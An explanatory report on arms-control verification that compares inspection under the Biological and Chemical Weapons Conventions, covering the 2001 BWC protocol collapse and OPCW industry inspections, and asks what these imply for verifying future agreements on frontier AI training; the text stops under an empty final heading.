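# Is frontier AI more like biology or chemistry for arms-control inspectors?

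## What must an inspector establish when a technology has peaceful uses?

Two treaties ban weapons that work by poison or disease. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 (BWC) covers germs and toxins, and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 (CWC) covers toxic chemicals. Most states belong to both, but only the CWC has inspectors. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sends them into ordinary chemical plants. It carried out 200 industry inspections in 39 states in 2025, according to its *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). The BWC has no equivalent body to inspect vaccine plants or microbiology laboratories.

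Researchers now study that contrast for what it implies about artificial intelligence. Some expect that governments may one day agree to limit frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, and such an agreement would need a way to check compliance. Chemistry, biology and AI are all dual use, meaning that each has permitted civilian uses as well as prohibited or military ones. An inspector at a missile silo only has to find the missile, but finding equipment at a dual-use site is very little evidence of a violation, because the owner has a lawful reason to have it.

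### Two bans that turn on purpose

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which entered into force in 1975, was the first multilateral treaty to ban an entire category of weapons of mass destruction. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had prohibited only the use of such weapons. Parties to the BWC promise never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' reference page *Biological Weapons Convention*. A party that suspects a violation can consult the other state or ask the UN Security Council to investigate. Talks on an inspection system collapsed in 2001. Verification is now back on the agenda of a working group, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). The group's last session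 runs from 7 to 11 December 2026, ahead of a review conference in 2027. Its draft text on verification mostly concerns what future discussions might cover, so adopting it would not by itself establish inspections.

The CWC, in force since 1997, forbids its 193 parties to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons, and obliges them to destroy any they have. Under the treaty, a toxic chemical, or a precursor that reacts to form one, counts as a weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and holds it in types and quantities that fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical weapons, law enforcement, and military uses that do not depend on toxicity. States declare the plants that handle certain chemicals, and the OPCW inspects a selection of them each year.

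Both treaties, then, judge many activities by their purpose. In February 2026, for example, five European governments said they had concluded that the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny was killed with epibatidine, a toxin first found in a South American frog. Chemists had synthesized it since the 1990s and studied it as a possible painkiller, but gave up because the useful dose was too close to the dangerous one. The OPCW's Director-General replied to the governments that any toxic chemical, natural or synthetic, becomes a chemical weapon when someone uses its toxicity to kill or harm. He added that the BWC could also apply.

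A rule of this kind does not go out of date when somebody invents a new poison, but it is hard to enforce for the same reason. In *The INTENT Framework*, Bijl, Cürük and Ding defend the BWC's broad definition but regard the difficulty of proving intent as the treaty's critical weakness. They propose that assessors stop trying to prove intent and instead grade each facility on things they can observe, including unexplained stocks of dangerous agents, missing safety plans and refusal of audits. The worst grade could trigger an investigation. They acknowledge that a careless laboratory and a criminal one may receive similar grades.

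Analysts disagree about how much harm the BWC's lack of inspectors has done, and without inspectors there is no body of evidence to settle the question. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) recount in *Governing dual-use technologies* that the Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons programme while it was a party to the treaty, and that it took defectors to expose it. The arms-control analyst Jonathan Tucker estimated in about 2002, in *Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) Compliance Protocol*, that roughly a dozen countries possessed or actively sought such weapons, up from five when the treaty entered into force. Richard Guthrie of CBW Events is more positive about the treaty's first half-century, arguing that biological weapons did not become as widespread as many commentators had feared and that the BWC had a major part in that.

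### Checking a declaration

Verification means collecting evidence and judging from it whether a party complies with an agreement. Suppose a state has joined a treaty against nerve agents and has a plant that makes 500 tonnes of insecticide a year. With some changes, the plant's reactors could make a nerve agent. The state reports the plant's address, product and annual output to the inspectorate, which makes the plant a declared facility. If the state also has a plant in a forest that it doesn't report, that plant is an undeclared, or covert, facility.

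Inspectors must establish that a state's declaration is both correct and complete. It is correct if the declared sites do what the state said they do, so a plant declared as making about 500 tonnes of insecticide makes that amount and nothing else. It is complete if the state left nothing relevant undeclared, such as a second plant in a forest. Inspectors can largely check correctness at the factory by comparing deliveries of raw material with sales, examining the pipework and questioning the staff. Completeness concerns the state's whole territory, and even a thorough visit to the insecticide plant will not reveal a building 300 kilometres away.

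Syria is a real example. It joined the CWC in 2013 and declared a stockpile, and the OPCW verified the destruction of what Syria had declared, but inspectors kept reporting that something was missing. The declaration was "neither accurate nor complete", according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session of the Conference* (2025), and the former authorities had deliberately left out important parts of the programme. Access improved only after the Assad government fell in December 2024. By March 2026 the OPCW was counting more than 100 locations that may have played some part in the programme, and 19 of the 26 questions it had raised about Syria's declarations remained open. In January 2026 a team travelled to a military base near Aleppo to examine 75 undeclared cylinders, but was told on arrival that they had gone, reportedly to a scrapyard. In August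 2026 inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs that Syria had never declared, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). For about a decade, then, inspectors could establish that the declaration was wrong but could not find everything missing from it. This is much less than most people expect from inspection, although it is still much more than the BWC offers.

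No inspectorate can prove that a state is innocent. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) propose a more realistic standard in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*. They ask for warning signs early and reliable enough that inspectors are very likely to detect a violation before the violator gains a meaningful advantage.

### Why states resist inspection

To meet that standard, the inspectors at the insecticide plant would like to go anywhere, take samples from any pipe, read every shipping record and talk to workers alone. The owner has reasons to object that are unrelated to nerve agents. The samples may reveal a catalyst that competitors would pay to learn about, and the shipping records may show what the army buys and where it stores it.

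Tucker describes equal rights and obligations as the "golden rule" of multilateral arms control: if Washington wants inspectors in Russian or Iranian biotechnology plants, American companies must admit them too. When the United States rejected the draft inspection system for the BWC, its officials complained that visits would endanger trade secrets and legitimate biodefence research, and would fail to stop determined cheats. Both objections are reasonable, but they call for opposite remedies, because giving inspectors more access helps them catch cheats but also exposes more secrets. Political scientists who study the problem ask how easily an observer can tell permitted from prohibited use (distinguishability) and how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology (integration).

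In their study of dual-use agreements, Wasil and colleagues expect states to accept more openness about AI as they come to see it as riskier. That is plausible, but the BWC is an awkward precedent because its inspection system failed even though few governments doubted that biological weapons were dangerous.

### How a frontier AI model is made

Developers make frontier models using specialized chips that perform enormous numbers of simple calculations in parallel. The H100, which the American company Nvidia introduced in 2022, became the standard point of comparison. One chip is far too slow to make a frontier model, so developers install thousands of them in a data center. This building supplies electricity and cooling, and links the chips through a fast network so that they can work on one task.

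The chips' task is the training run. A model starts as a very long list of numbers with no useful content. The chips feed it text, have it predict what comes next, compare its prediction with the actual text, and adjust the numbers slightly to improve the next prediction. They repeat this over trillions of words, for weeks or months. Later stages reward the model for solving problems or behaving as the developer wants.

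Training produces a set of model weights, the final values of the numbers that make up the model. Anyone can copy them like any other file. A model with one trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive small enough for a coat pocket.

Most models then go through downstream modification, meaning any change after the main training run. In fine-tuning, a developer continues training the model on a smaller set of examples, perhaps to make it better at law or to stop it refusing certain requests. In distillation, a developer trains another model, usually a smaller one, to imitate the first. Both normally need far less computation than the original run. The last stage is use, which engineers call inference. The weights are loaded onto chips, and the model answers questions or carries out tasks. Inference can run on the same chips as training, so a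 hall full of busy processors may be serving customers or training the next model, just as the reactors in the invented factory may hold insecticide or something more dangerous.

Analysts measure computing in two units. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer, and the size of a training run is its total number of FLOP. In their paper on verification methods, Wasil and colleagues put the most powerful models of 2024 at about 10^25 FLOP, a one followed by 25 zeros, and developers have since gone well beyond that. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100 chip. Analysts use it to compare clusters built from different chips, so 1,000 chips that are each twice as fast as an H100 count as 2,000 H100-equivalents. In the factory comparison, FLOP correspond to the tonnes produced and H100-equivalents to the size of the reactors.

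A developer with fewer chips can reach the same total amount of training computation by running them for longer. An H100 can perform about 10^15 FLOP per second in a number format common in training, and large runs might achieve 40 percent of that in practice, or 4 × 10^14. At that rate, a run of 10^25 FLOP would take a single chip 2.5 × 10^10 seconds, or nearly 800 years. It would take 10,000 chips about 29 days, and 1,000 chips a little over nine months if the smaller cluster is equally efficient.

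This is one reason to limit both the work and the equipment, and Wasil and colleagues consider violations of both kinds of limit. An agreement might prohibit training runs that exceed a set number of FLOP or lack a licence, and it might restrict the data or algorithms that developers use. It might also cap the capacity of data centers, or specify where they may be located and how their chips may be connected. A compute threshold is the amount of computation or chip capacity above which an agreement's rules apply. A more drastic agreement would reserve the most advanced development for one joint international project and ban it everywhere else. No treaty of any of these kinds is in force.

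Unlike the BWC and the CWC, a compute threshold would depend on the size of a training run, not its purpose, so an inspector who can measure the run would not need to establish what the developer intended. But the number of operations is only a proxy for what the finished model can do, which is what governments worry about. If an agreement also exempted medical research, for example, or banned models for particular military uses, the inspector would have to judge purposes again.

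### Four tests for comparing the technologies

Whether frontier AI would be closer to chemistry or to biology depends on four properties that affect an inspector's work.

The smaller a hidden facility can be and still produce something dangerous, the harder it is to establish completeness. According to Tucker, chemical weapons matter militarily only in multi-ton quantities, while relatively small amounts of a biological agent can be enough. The CWC's definition of a chemical weapons production facility excludes plants with a capacity of less than one tonne of the relevant chemicals. For AI, the measures of size would be chips, electricity and floor space.

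An inspector must also establish what can be counted. Inspectors do best with objects whose number changes only when somebody makes, moves or destroys one, such as cylinders and bombs. Bacteria, however, multiply. According to Tucker, modern fermentation equipment can turn a seed culture, the small starting stock of an organism, into a militarily significant quantity within days. AI involves chips, which are manufactured objects, and weights, which are files.

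Samples matter because they can contradict a declaration. In August 2025, the OPCW took a sample at an undeclared location in Syria, and it contained a chemical warfare agent and its breakdown products. An advanced biological plant may leave less evidence. Tucker notes that its built-in cleaning systems could remove all trace of an agent in a few hours. A data center has no residue to swab, so an inspector would depend on what the chips, stored files and operating records still contain.

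Finally, inspection can expose trade secrets. The CWC's managed access rules let a site shield secrets unrelated to compliance, so a chemical company can cover a control panel or withhold a recipe while inspectors test for nerve agent. But an AI developer's most valuable secret may be what the inspector has come to examine, the model's weights, and anyone who leaves with a copy of them has taken the product itself.

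## Why did the negotiations on biological inspections collapse in 2001?

Between 1995 and 2001, about fifty states negotiated a protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), a legally binding addition that would have provided for declarations, visits and investigations. In July 2001 the United States rejected it, and the talks broke up less than four weeks later. The cause matters to the comparison with AI. If the talks failed because biological weapons are too easy to hide, talks on any other technology that is easy to hide would probably fail too. But if they failed because governments disagreed over trade and secrecy, the same could happen even with a technology that is easy to inspect.

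### A treaty without inspectors

When governments drafted the BWC, the Soviet Union would not accept foreign inspectors, and the United States, which had renounced its own biological weapons in 1969, agreed to do without them. Kenneth Ward, deputy head of the American delegation to the protocol talks until February 2001, describes the result as self-policing in *The BWC Protocol* (2004). The Security Council could investigate an accusation, but the Soviet Union had a veto there.

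In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The plant was part of a secret weapons programme that the Soviet Union had expanded after signing the treaty. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat. American officials suspected the plant but had no right to inspect it. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the offensive work at Sverdlovsk in 1992.

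His admission led Russia, the United States and Britain to agree in September 1992 to open their non-military biological sites to one another. American and British experts visited four Russian sites in 1993 and 1994, and Russian experts visited sites in the other two countries, including two that belonged to the drug company Pfizer. The governments then needed rules for visiting military sites, where most of the suspicion lay, but they never agreed on any. The visits stopped, and Russia's military biological laboratories stayed closed to visitors. This was a bad sign for a wider system, since the effort had failed even though only three states had to agree and one of them had already confessed.

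### What the experts concluded

Several governments had wanted to begin negotiating inspections in 1991, at one of the conferences that review the BWC every five years. The United States blocked the talks, arguing that verification would be extraordinarily difficult and that no international body could achieve it. As a compromise, the parties set up a group of government scientists, known as VEREX, to study which measures were feasible.

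VEREX met in 1992 and 1993 and examined 21 measures. Some, such as declarations, satellite images and surveys of scientific publications, work from a distance, while others, such as interviews, sampling and equipment inspections, require a visit. The experts concluded that no single measure could establish compliance, but that some, especially in combination, could increase confidence in it to varying degrees.

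Ward calls these results vague and inconclusive, and thinks VEREX mainly gave supporters of a protocol something to do while they waited for American policy to change. In *Allergic Reaction*, a summer 2001 article defending the protocol, the biologist Barbara Hatch Rosenberg took the same report as confirmation that useful measures existed. Both readings have some merit, because the experts had found useful tools but had not estimated how often those tools would expose a determined violator.

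President Bill Clinton's administration shared its predecessor's doubts about verification, but it changed American policy after concluding that a weaker protocol could still deter violations by making biological activities more open. By then the parties had learned of Iraq's biological weapons programme, and most governments had signed the CWC, which suggested that countries could at least negotiate inspections of a dual-use industry.

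### Four aims in one mandate

A special conference in September 1994 created the Ad Hoc Group, which began work in 1995 and could adopt measures only by consensus. Its mandate combined what different governments wanted. Western states wanted compliance measures and a stronger version of the voluntary information exchange that the parties had begun in the 1980s. Russia insisted on definitions of the treaty's terms, and developing countries insisted on measures to carry out Article X, which promises the parties access to biological equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful purposes.

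States also disagreed about trade under Article X. A fermenter can grow vaccine or anthrax, so exporting states refuse some sales. Many of them coordinate their controls through the Australia Group, an informal arrangement that many developing countries regard as discriminatory.

The Americans also disagreed among themselves. According to Ward, one faction in Washington wanted to copy the CWC, with broad declarations, random inspections and a large organization to run them. Its opponents thought the CWC was a false analogy, because biological weapons were much easier to hide, and wanted limited declarations, a small organization and strong powers to investigate specific accusations. The European Union favoured the CWC model. The dispute lasted from 1995 to 2000 and deprived the talks of the American leadership that had helped conclude earlier treaties.

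### What the composite text would have required

By the spring of 2001 the working draft contained about 1,400 brackets around disputed wording. On 30 March the group's Hungarian chairman, Tibor Tóth, offered a 210-page compromise, which became known as the composite text. He told delegations he intended it to make all of them unhappy, according to *Hurdles Cleared, Obstacles Remaining* (2001) by Jenni Rissanen, who followed the talks in Geneva for the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group.

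Under the protocol, states would first have had to summarize any offensive programme they had run between 1946 and the date the BWC took effect for them, and describe their defensive work in the ten years before the protocol took effect. They would then have reported each year on the sites most useful to a violator. These included vaccine plants, but most pharmaceutical factories would have been exempt.

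Biodefence was difficult to handle because a laboratory that tests protection against a germ may have to study how the germ causes disease and spreads through the air. Tóth proposed that states summarize their whole biodefence programme but identify only some of the sites. A site that studied virulence or airborne germs, for example, would have to be identified if it had more than 15 staff or took up 15 person-years of work. A state with fewer than ten such sites could list the largest, as long as they made up 80 percent of the effort. If no site met these criteria, a threshold of two staff or two person-years would apply. Rissanen reported fears that this would treat states with large and small programmes unequally, because a small country might have to declare a laboratory that a large one could leave out.

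Inspectors would have visited randomly selected declared sites. These "transparency visits" were meant to increase confidence that a declaration was consistent, which is a weaker aim than confirming that it was accurate. If a declaration remained unclear, including on whether a state had left out a relevant site, a clarification visit could have followed. The host state would have controlled access during visits, and inspectors would not have been allowed to take samples.

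Serious accusations could lead to a challenge investigation of a suspect facility, an alleged attack or a suspicious outbreak of disease. An Executive Council of member states took part in deciding whether to proceed. Pakistan demanded the right to refuse an investigation on grounds of national security, but Tóth did not include it. Rosenberg admitted that a government could still have kept inspectors out, but she expected that a refusal would increase suspicion and lead other states to watch the country more closely by their own means.

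### The American objections

The last scheduled session opened on 23 July 2001. Within two days some fifty states, nearly all the participants, had accepted the composite text as a basis for finishing the negotiations, as Rissanen reported in *A Turning Point to Nowhere?* (2001). On 25 July Ambassador Donald Mahley, the head of the American delegation, announced that the United States could not support the text "even with changes". He also rejected the whole approach behind it and promised other ideas in the coming months. A State Department official said that a review by George W. Bush's new administration had found 37 problems with the draft.

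Mahley argued mainly that visits would burden compliant facilities without catching violators. Inspectors would have "almost no chance of discovering anything useful" at a facility with something to hide (quoted in Whitehair and Brugger, *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*). A violator could also hide significant work at sites it did not have to declare.

Rosenberg had answered Mahley's argument before he made it. American officials call a treaty verifiable only if they can be highly confident of detecting a violation before it becomes a military threat. She pointed out that the protocol was not designed to meet that standard. Its purpose was to raise suspicions or settle them, so that intelligence agencies would know where to look. Mahley had told Congress in September 2000 that the United States never expected the protocol to make the BWC effectively verifiable.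 He said the United States wanted more openness about dual-use sites, which could complicate cheating.

The defenders took their theory of deterrence from Douglas MacEachin, a former deputy director for intelligence at the CIA. On this theory, a visit can be useful even if inspectors never find a weapon. A state that wants biological weapons would ideally use a commercial plant as cover, since the plant has a lawful reason to buy fermenters and growth media. But if the state must declare the plant, inspectors may visit and notice that the equipment does not fit the product. The state would therefore move the work to a secret site, where it has no cover for its purchases and any evidence of activity is harder to explain.

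That reply fully answers the complaint that the protocol would not catch every cheat, but it does much less to show that the protocol would have deterred cheating. Rosenberg cited the UN inspectors in Iraq, who were good at spotting inconsistencies in a site's stated purpose. But they worked under Security Council resolutions imposed on a defeated country and had far stronger rights than Tóth's visitors would have had. She also cited 12 trial visits by other countries, all of which concluded that visits would increase confidence in compliance and could protect confidential information. The hosts were cooperating, so the trials are better evidence that visits can protect secrets than that they can find hidden weapons work.

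American negotiators had also helped weaken the text. According to Rosenberg, they insisted on loopholes for biodefence sites and were responsible for the ban on sampling and the host's control of access. They had opposed declaring any production plants except those that make vaccines, yet Washington then complained that the text did not cover all the relevant facilities. Almost every other Western government had wanted a stronger text.

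Mahley's other main objection was that visits would endanger biodefence work and commercial secrets. The drug industry was particularly worried about its secrets. Ten months earlier, Mahley had told Congress that experience with the CWC showed that inspectors could protect confidential information, and that he was confident of achieving the same for biology. The composite text was in several ways less intrusive than the CWC, and Australia told the session that it did not share the American assessment of the risk. The objection about biodefence is harder to answer, because a state's research on its own vulnerabilities could help an attacker. Even the European Union accepted that no country would agree to reduce its security through excessive openness. But the text would already have left many defence sites undeclared.

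Finally, Mahley objected to other governments' demands, especially for an end to existing export controls. He said the BWC was "a disarmament, not a trade treaty". But the draft he was rejecting left out most of what they wanted. Tóth's article on transfers contained guidelines with no hard obligations and left each state full discretion over its exports. Mahley's objection is strong only if other states would have refused to sign without more concessions on exports, as Ward believes.

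### Would the talks have failed anyway?

Ward argues that they would. Some of the states negotiating the protocol were themselves suspected of violating the BWC, and in the 1990s Washington publicly raised concerns about Russia, China and Iran. He thinks Russia wanted to use the protocol to weaken the treaty. Russia proposed definitions of more than a dozen terms, which led an exasperated Canadian delegate to ask whether the Soviet Union had violated the BWC because it did not know what the words meant.

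Russia also wanted threshold quantities for pathogens and toxins, below which a facility would count as compliant. If the threshold for a bacterium were ten grams, a weapons laboratory that kept nine would count as compliant, although it could soon grow far more. The BWC's existing test, which is based on purpose, has no such gap. Russia at first wanted only the Security Council to be able to authorize investigations, which would have given Moscow a veto, and later proposed to exclude evidence from defectors. With China, it demanded the removal of investigations into suspicious outbreaks of disease, such as the one in Sverdlovsk.

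The demands on trade were just as far from the Western position. Iran, India, Pakistan and China led a proposal that would have required states to license an export whenever the buyer's government promised peaceful use. If the exporter still refused, a panel of experts could overrule it by majority vote. According to Ward, the exporter could have won only by showing that the buyer was engaged in prohibited work, which would have revealed its own intelligence sources. The same proposal would have abolished the Australia Group. Developing countries also wanted fewer random visits in any year when requests for technical assistance visits exceeded the plan, so enough requests could have eliminated random visits altogether.

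In May 2001 seven states, including China, Iran and Pakistan, called for a return to the old draft with its 1,400 brackets. Ward thinks the talks reached an impasse at that point.

Rissanen's reports from the July session support the opposite view. Iran said it was ready to discuss the composite text, Cuba was willing to negotiate on it, and India thought that solutions could be found within it. An official close to the talks told Whitehair and Brugger that the United States was the only country that did not support the protocol at that session. But some delegates suspected that others had endorsed the text to gain easy political credit, knowing that the United States would reject it, so these countries may have risked very little by making their offers. Australia, which regretted the American decision, also warned that the outcome depended on much more than the United States.

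Ward and Rosenberg both had a stake in the argument. Ward had served in the delegation he was defending, leaving a month before Tóth presented the composite text, and Rosenberg was campaigning for the protocol. No one can establish whether Iran would have signed without concessions on exports, because after the American announcement it never had to decide. Ward shows that agreement was much further off than the fifty endorsements suggested, but not that it was impossible. The CWC negotiations had also entered their final bargaining with major disputes unresolved, and their chairman's text survived, though Ward considered the dissatisfaction with Tóth's text unprecedented.

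### How much was technical?

After Mahley's speech, most delegations did not want to continue without the United States, which had the world's largest biotechnology industry. Some diplomats expected China and Russia to stay out too, leaving only the protocol's supporters to inspect one another. The group spent the remaining three weeks on a report about its own work. Cuba and Iran wanted the report to blame the United States by name, the Americans refused, and a proposal to write "one delegation" instead did not settle the dispute. The session ended in the early hours of 18 August without a report.

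On the final day of the review conference that December, the United States proposed ending the Ad Hoc Group's mandate. Other delegations were furious, and the conference adjourned for a year to avoid complete failure. The mandate still legally exists, but the group has not met since.

No version of the protocol could have guaranteed the detection of most violations, because a few kilograms of a biological agent can kill thousands of people and a violator may need only a single room of equipment. The Clinton administration and the European Union knew this but kept negotiating. Secretary of State Colin Powell claimed that the Clinton administration would probably have rejected the protocol too. Elisa Harris, who coordinated biological weapons policy on Clinton's National Security Council, disagreed, writing in August 2001 that it would have embraced the protocol. The US administration changed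 between Mahley's testimony in September 2000 and his speech in July 2001, while the technical problem stayed the same.

The collapse was mainly political. The disputes over exports and definitions would have been hard to settle even with perfect detectors. Biology made the politics harder because the protocol could provide only some deterrence and some useful grounds for suspicion, which made it easy to reject once a government decided that the drawbacks were serious. For AI, the episode is better evidence about how governments behave when inspection offers modest benefits than about whether inspection is possible.

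### Verification returns to the agenda

For two decades after 2001, the parties met regularly but did not resume negotiations on inspections. In 2022 they created a working group on strengthening the treaty, with verification as one of its seven subjects. The group must adopt its conclusions by consensus, according to the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025). The same rule had stopped the Ad Hoc Group. Without the rule, some states could have continued negotiating in 2001, according to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025). They would still have had to judge what a protocol was worth without the United States.

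In September 2025 President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the BWC "by pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Russia called the proposal brilliant. *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025) argues that the announcement was valuable mainly as a political signal from a government that had long resisted such proposals. Fluegel suggested that AI might scan public information for hints of a secret programme, but he found no experts who thought it could fill the treaty's verification gap by itself, and some increasingly doubt that true verification is possible.

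The United States did not follow up with details of the system. At an event American officials held in Geneva on 15 December 2025, Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno listed possible uses of AI, such as helping governments fill in their annual information forms, flagging worrying research and screening orders for synthetic DNA. He did not mention verification until his last paragraph and did not connect it with AI, according to The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed*. The United States also submitted no working paper on the system.

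The negotiations themselves have progressed further. By February 2026 the parties had agreed that the 2027 review conference should set up a new group on compliance and verification, according to CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). They disagreed about whether all its measures must be legally binding. The United States wanted verification to focus on the treaty's core bans and the duty to destroy existing weapons, while others wanted it to also cover Article X.

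The working group's ninth session, in August 2026, ended with only a procedural report. Delegations had by then agreed, at least informally, on 93.5 percent of the draft final report, but any government can still withdraw its consent if the full report is not adopted. Iran and Russia had raised objections in the preceding sessions. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) noted that export controls remained among the most contested subjects. Some states demanded easier access to technology, while others defended their right to refuse a sale.

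The group's final session opened on 7 December 2026. In a video message, UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned that AI and advances in biotechnology were making it easier to obtain the means to develop biological weapons (The Brussels Times, *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, 2026). Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, had warned in August that the whole process could implode without an agreement. CBW Events reported that some delegates were already wondering about another forum. An obvious candidate is the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which has no equivalent of the disputed Article X.

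## How does inspection of the chemical industry work?

The CWC provides for the kind of routine inspections that negotiators on biological weapons failed to agree on. Its Verification Annex sets the rules. What a factory has to report, and how often it can expect inspections, depends mainly on which chemicals it handles and in what amounts.

### Schedules and tonnages

The treaty puts the chemicals of most concern on three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 contains warfare agents such as sarin and mustard gas, and some of their immediate precursors, which have little or no peaceful use. A state may make them only for research, medicine or protection against chemical weapons, and may hold no more than one tonne in total. Schedule 2 contains chemicals that could contribute significantly to a weapons programme but also have some commercial uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used in inks and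 dyes but can be turned into mustard gas in one reaction. Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene, which caused most of the gas deaths of the First World War and is now a raw material for plastics.

A fourth category, "other chemical production facilities", covers plants that make large amounts of organic chemicals that are not on any schedule. They matter because some have equipment that could also make a warfare agent. The rules are stricter for chemicals that contain phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine, which are found in many warfare agents (US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, *Regime for Other Chemical Production Facilities*). An insecticide plant making 500 tonnes a year would probably belong in this category, since many insecticides contain phosphorus. Sites that make only explosives or hydrocarbons are exempt.

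| Category | Declaration required above (per year) | Inspection possible above (per year) | Minimum notice | Longest visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2 | 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes | 48 hours | 96 hours |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |
| Other chemicals with phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |
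| Other organic chemicals | 200 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |

The Schedule 3 figures come from FAS's *Regime for Schedule 3 Chemicals and Facilities Related to Such Chemicals*. Inspectors and the host government can agree to extend any of these visits.

### One plant, from declaration to report

Suppose a company makes 60 tonnes of thiodiglycol a year and sells it to ink manufacturers. According to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Regime for Schedule 2 Chemicals and Facilities Related to Such Chemicals*, the company's government must declare any plant that makes more than one tonne of this chemical a year, and the OPCW may inspect any plant that makes more than ten. Stopping production for a year does not exempt the plant, because the rules also count the previous three years and the year ahead.

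The company reports to a national authority, which passes the information to the OPCW. Britain's authority, the UKNA, deals with about 350 organisations a year, according to its *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*. The government must declare by early November what the plant expects to make in the coming year, and by the end of March what it made in the past year. If the company wins an unexpected order and plans an extra production run, the government must declare the run at least five days before it starts. About a quarter of the states that reported on their past activities in 2024 missed the March deadline.

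The declaration gives the plant's owner, address, building number and capacity, and whether its equipment also makes products other than thiodiglycol. It also gives how many tonnes of the chemical were produced, used, imported and exported, and for what purpose. Here the company would report that it sold the chemical to other firms to make ink.

The first inspection must take place within a year of the first declaration. The inspectors assess the plant's risk based on how toxic its chemicals are, how much it stores, and how easily somebody could convert it to make and load a warfare agent. They also draft a facility agreement, which sets the procedures for later visits. The OPCW then uses the risk assessment to decide how often to return, up to twice a year. It must choose dates that the company cannot predict.

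The company gets at least two days' warning of a later visit, and the inspectors can stay for four days. They follow the chemical through the plant, starting where the raw materials arrive, tracing the pipes to the reactors, looking at the reactors from the outside, and continuing to the storage tanks and the waste treatment. They check that the plant makes no Schedule 1 chemical, that its output matches the declaration, and that none of the thiodiglycol has gone to a prohibited use. If the company declared 60 tonnes but its shipping records cover only 52, they will ask to see the other eight tonnes in a tank or in the waste records. The treaty also allows chemical analysis, but inspectors took samples on only six of their 200 industry inspections in 2024.

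Before leaving, the team discusses its preliminary findings with the company and the national authority. It then writes a factual report, and the government can attach comments. If the report records an uncertainty about compliance, the OPCW's Director-General must ask the government to clarify it, and must inform the Executive Council if the uncertainty remains.

Inspectors almost never record an uncertainty. The OPCW (2025) reported none for 2024. Eleven inspections raised issues that needed further attention, and in 108 the inspectors recommended adding information to the declaration. They also found that three plants had filled in their declarations incorrectly and did not qualify for inspection. The inspections therefore improve the declarations. The lack of uncertainties is harder to interpret, because we would expect it if the declared industry were honest, but also if violators avoided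 declared plants.

### How often the inspectors come

At the end of 2024, 80 states had declared 5,502 industrial facilities, of which 5,072 were open to inspection. Dividing the number of inspectable sites in each category by the number of inspections that year gives a rough average time between visits.

| Category | Declared | Inspectable | Inspections in 2024 | Average time between visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
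| Schedule 1 | 28 | 28 | 11 | 2.5 years |
| Schedule 2 | 457 | 229 | 42 | 5.5 years |
| Schedule 3 | 400 | 374 | 10 | 37 years |
| Other facilities | 4,617 | 4,441 | 137 | 32 years |

Inspection rates vary somewhat around these averages. The OPCW visits riskier Schedule 2 sites more often and uses a weighted lottery to choose among Schedule 3 and other facilities. Some large sites fall into several categories, so a plant that has gone decades without an inspection under one category may have been inspected under another.

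How often a plant can be inspected also depends on how many others its country has. To protect countries with large chemical industries from constant visits, the treaty limits how many Schedule 3 and other facilities the OPCW may inspect in one country each year. The limit is three plus 5 percent of the country's declared sites in these categories, or 20, whichever is lower. A country with 100 such sites can receive up to eight inspections a year, an average of one per site every 12 or 13 years. A country with 1,000 sites can receive up to 20, an average of one per site every 50 years.

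Industry inspections have not fully recovered from the COVID-19 pandemic. The OPCW carried out 241 each year from 2015 to 2019, but only 82 in 2020 and 80 in 2021. Its members approved 210 for 2026 and 241 for 2027. In *Biennial Programme and Budget of the OPCW for 2026 and 2027* (2025), the Indian delegation urged the organization to ensure it reaches the higher number. The OPCW (2025) budgeted €82.9 million for 2026, including €33.2 million for verification, while 32 member states were behind on their payments. Even the full verification budget is small for a system that covers more than 5,000 factories and also has to deal with Syria.

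### What the inspectors have destroyed

The OPCW's greatest success has been verifying the destruction of weapons that governments admitted to owning. In July 2023 the United States finished destroying its declared stockpile. By then inspectors had verified the destruction of about 70,500 tonnes of the most dangerous category of chemical weapons, all that eight states had declared in that category. Fourteen states had also declared 97 factories for making chemical weapons, of which 74 no longer exist and 23 have been converted to peaceful use.

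Some old weapons remain. Japan left large numbers of chemical munitions in China during the Second World War, and by the end of 2024 the two countries had destroyed about 119,000 of the roughly 154,000 items that China had declared.

Verifying the destruction of a declared stockpile is the easiest task for inspectors. The owner has already listed the weapons and wants credit for destroying them, and inspectors can count them as they go into the furnace. The work still matters, because 70,500 tonnes of warfare agent no longer exist. But inspectors cannot tell from that figure how much the owners left off their lists.

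### Thin coverage of declared plants

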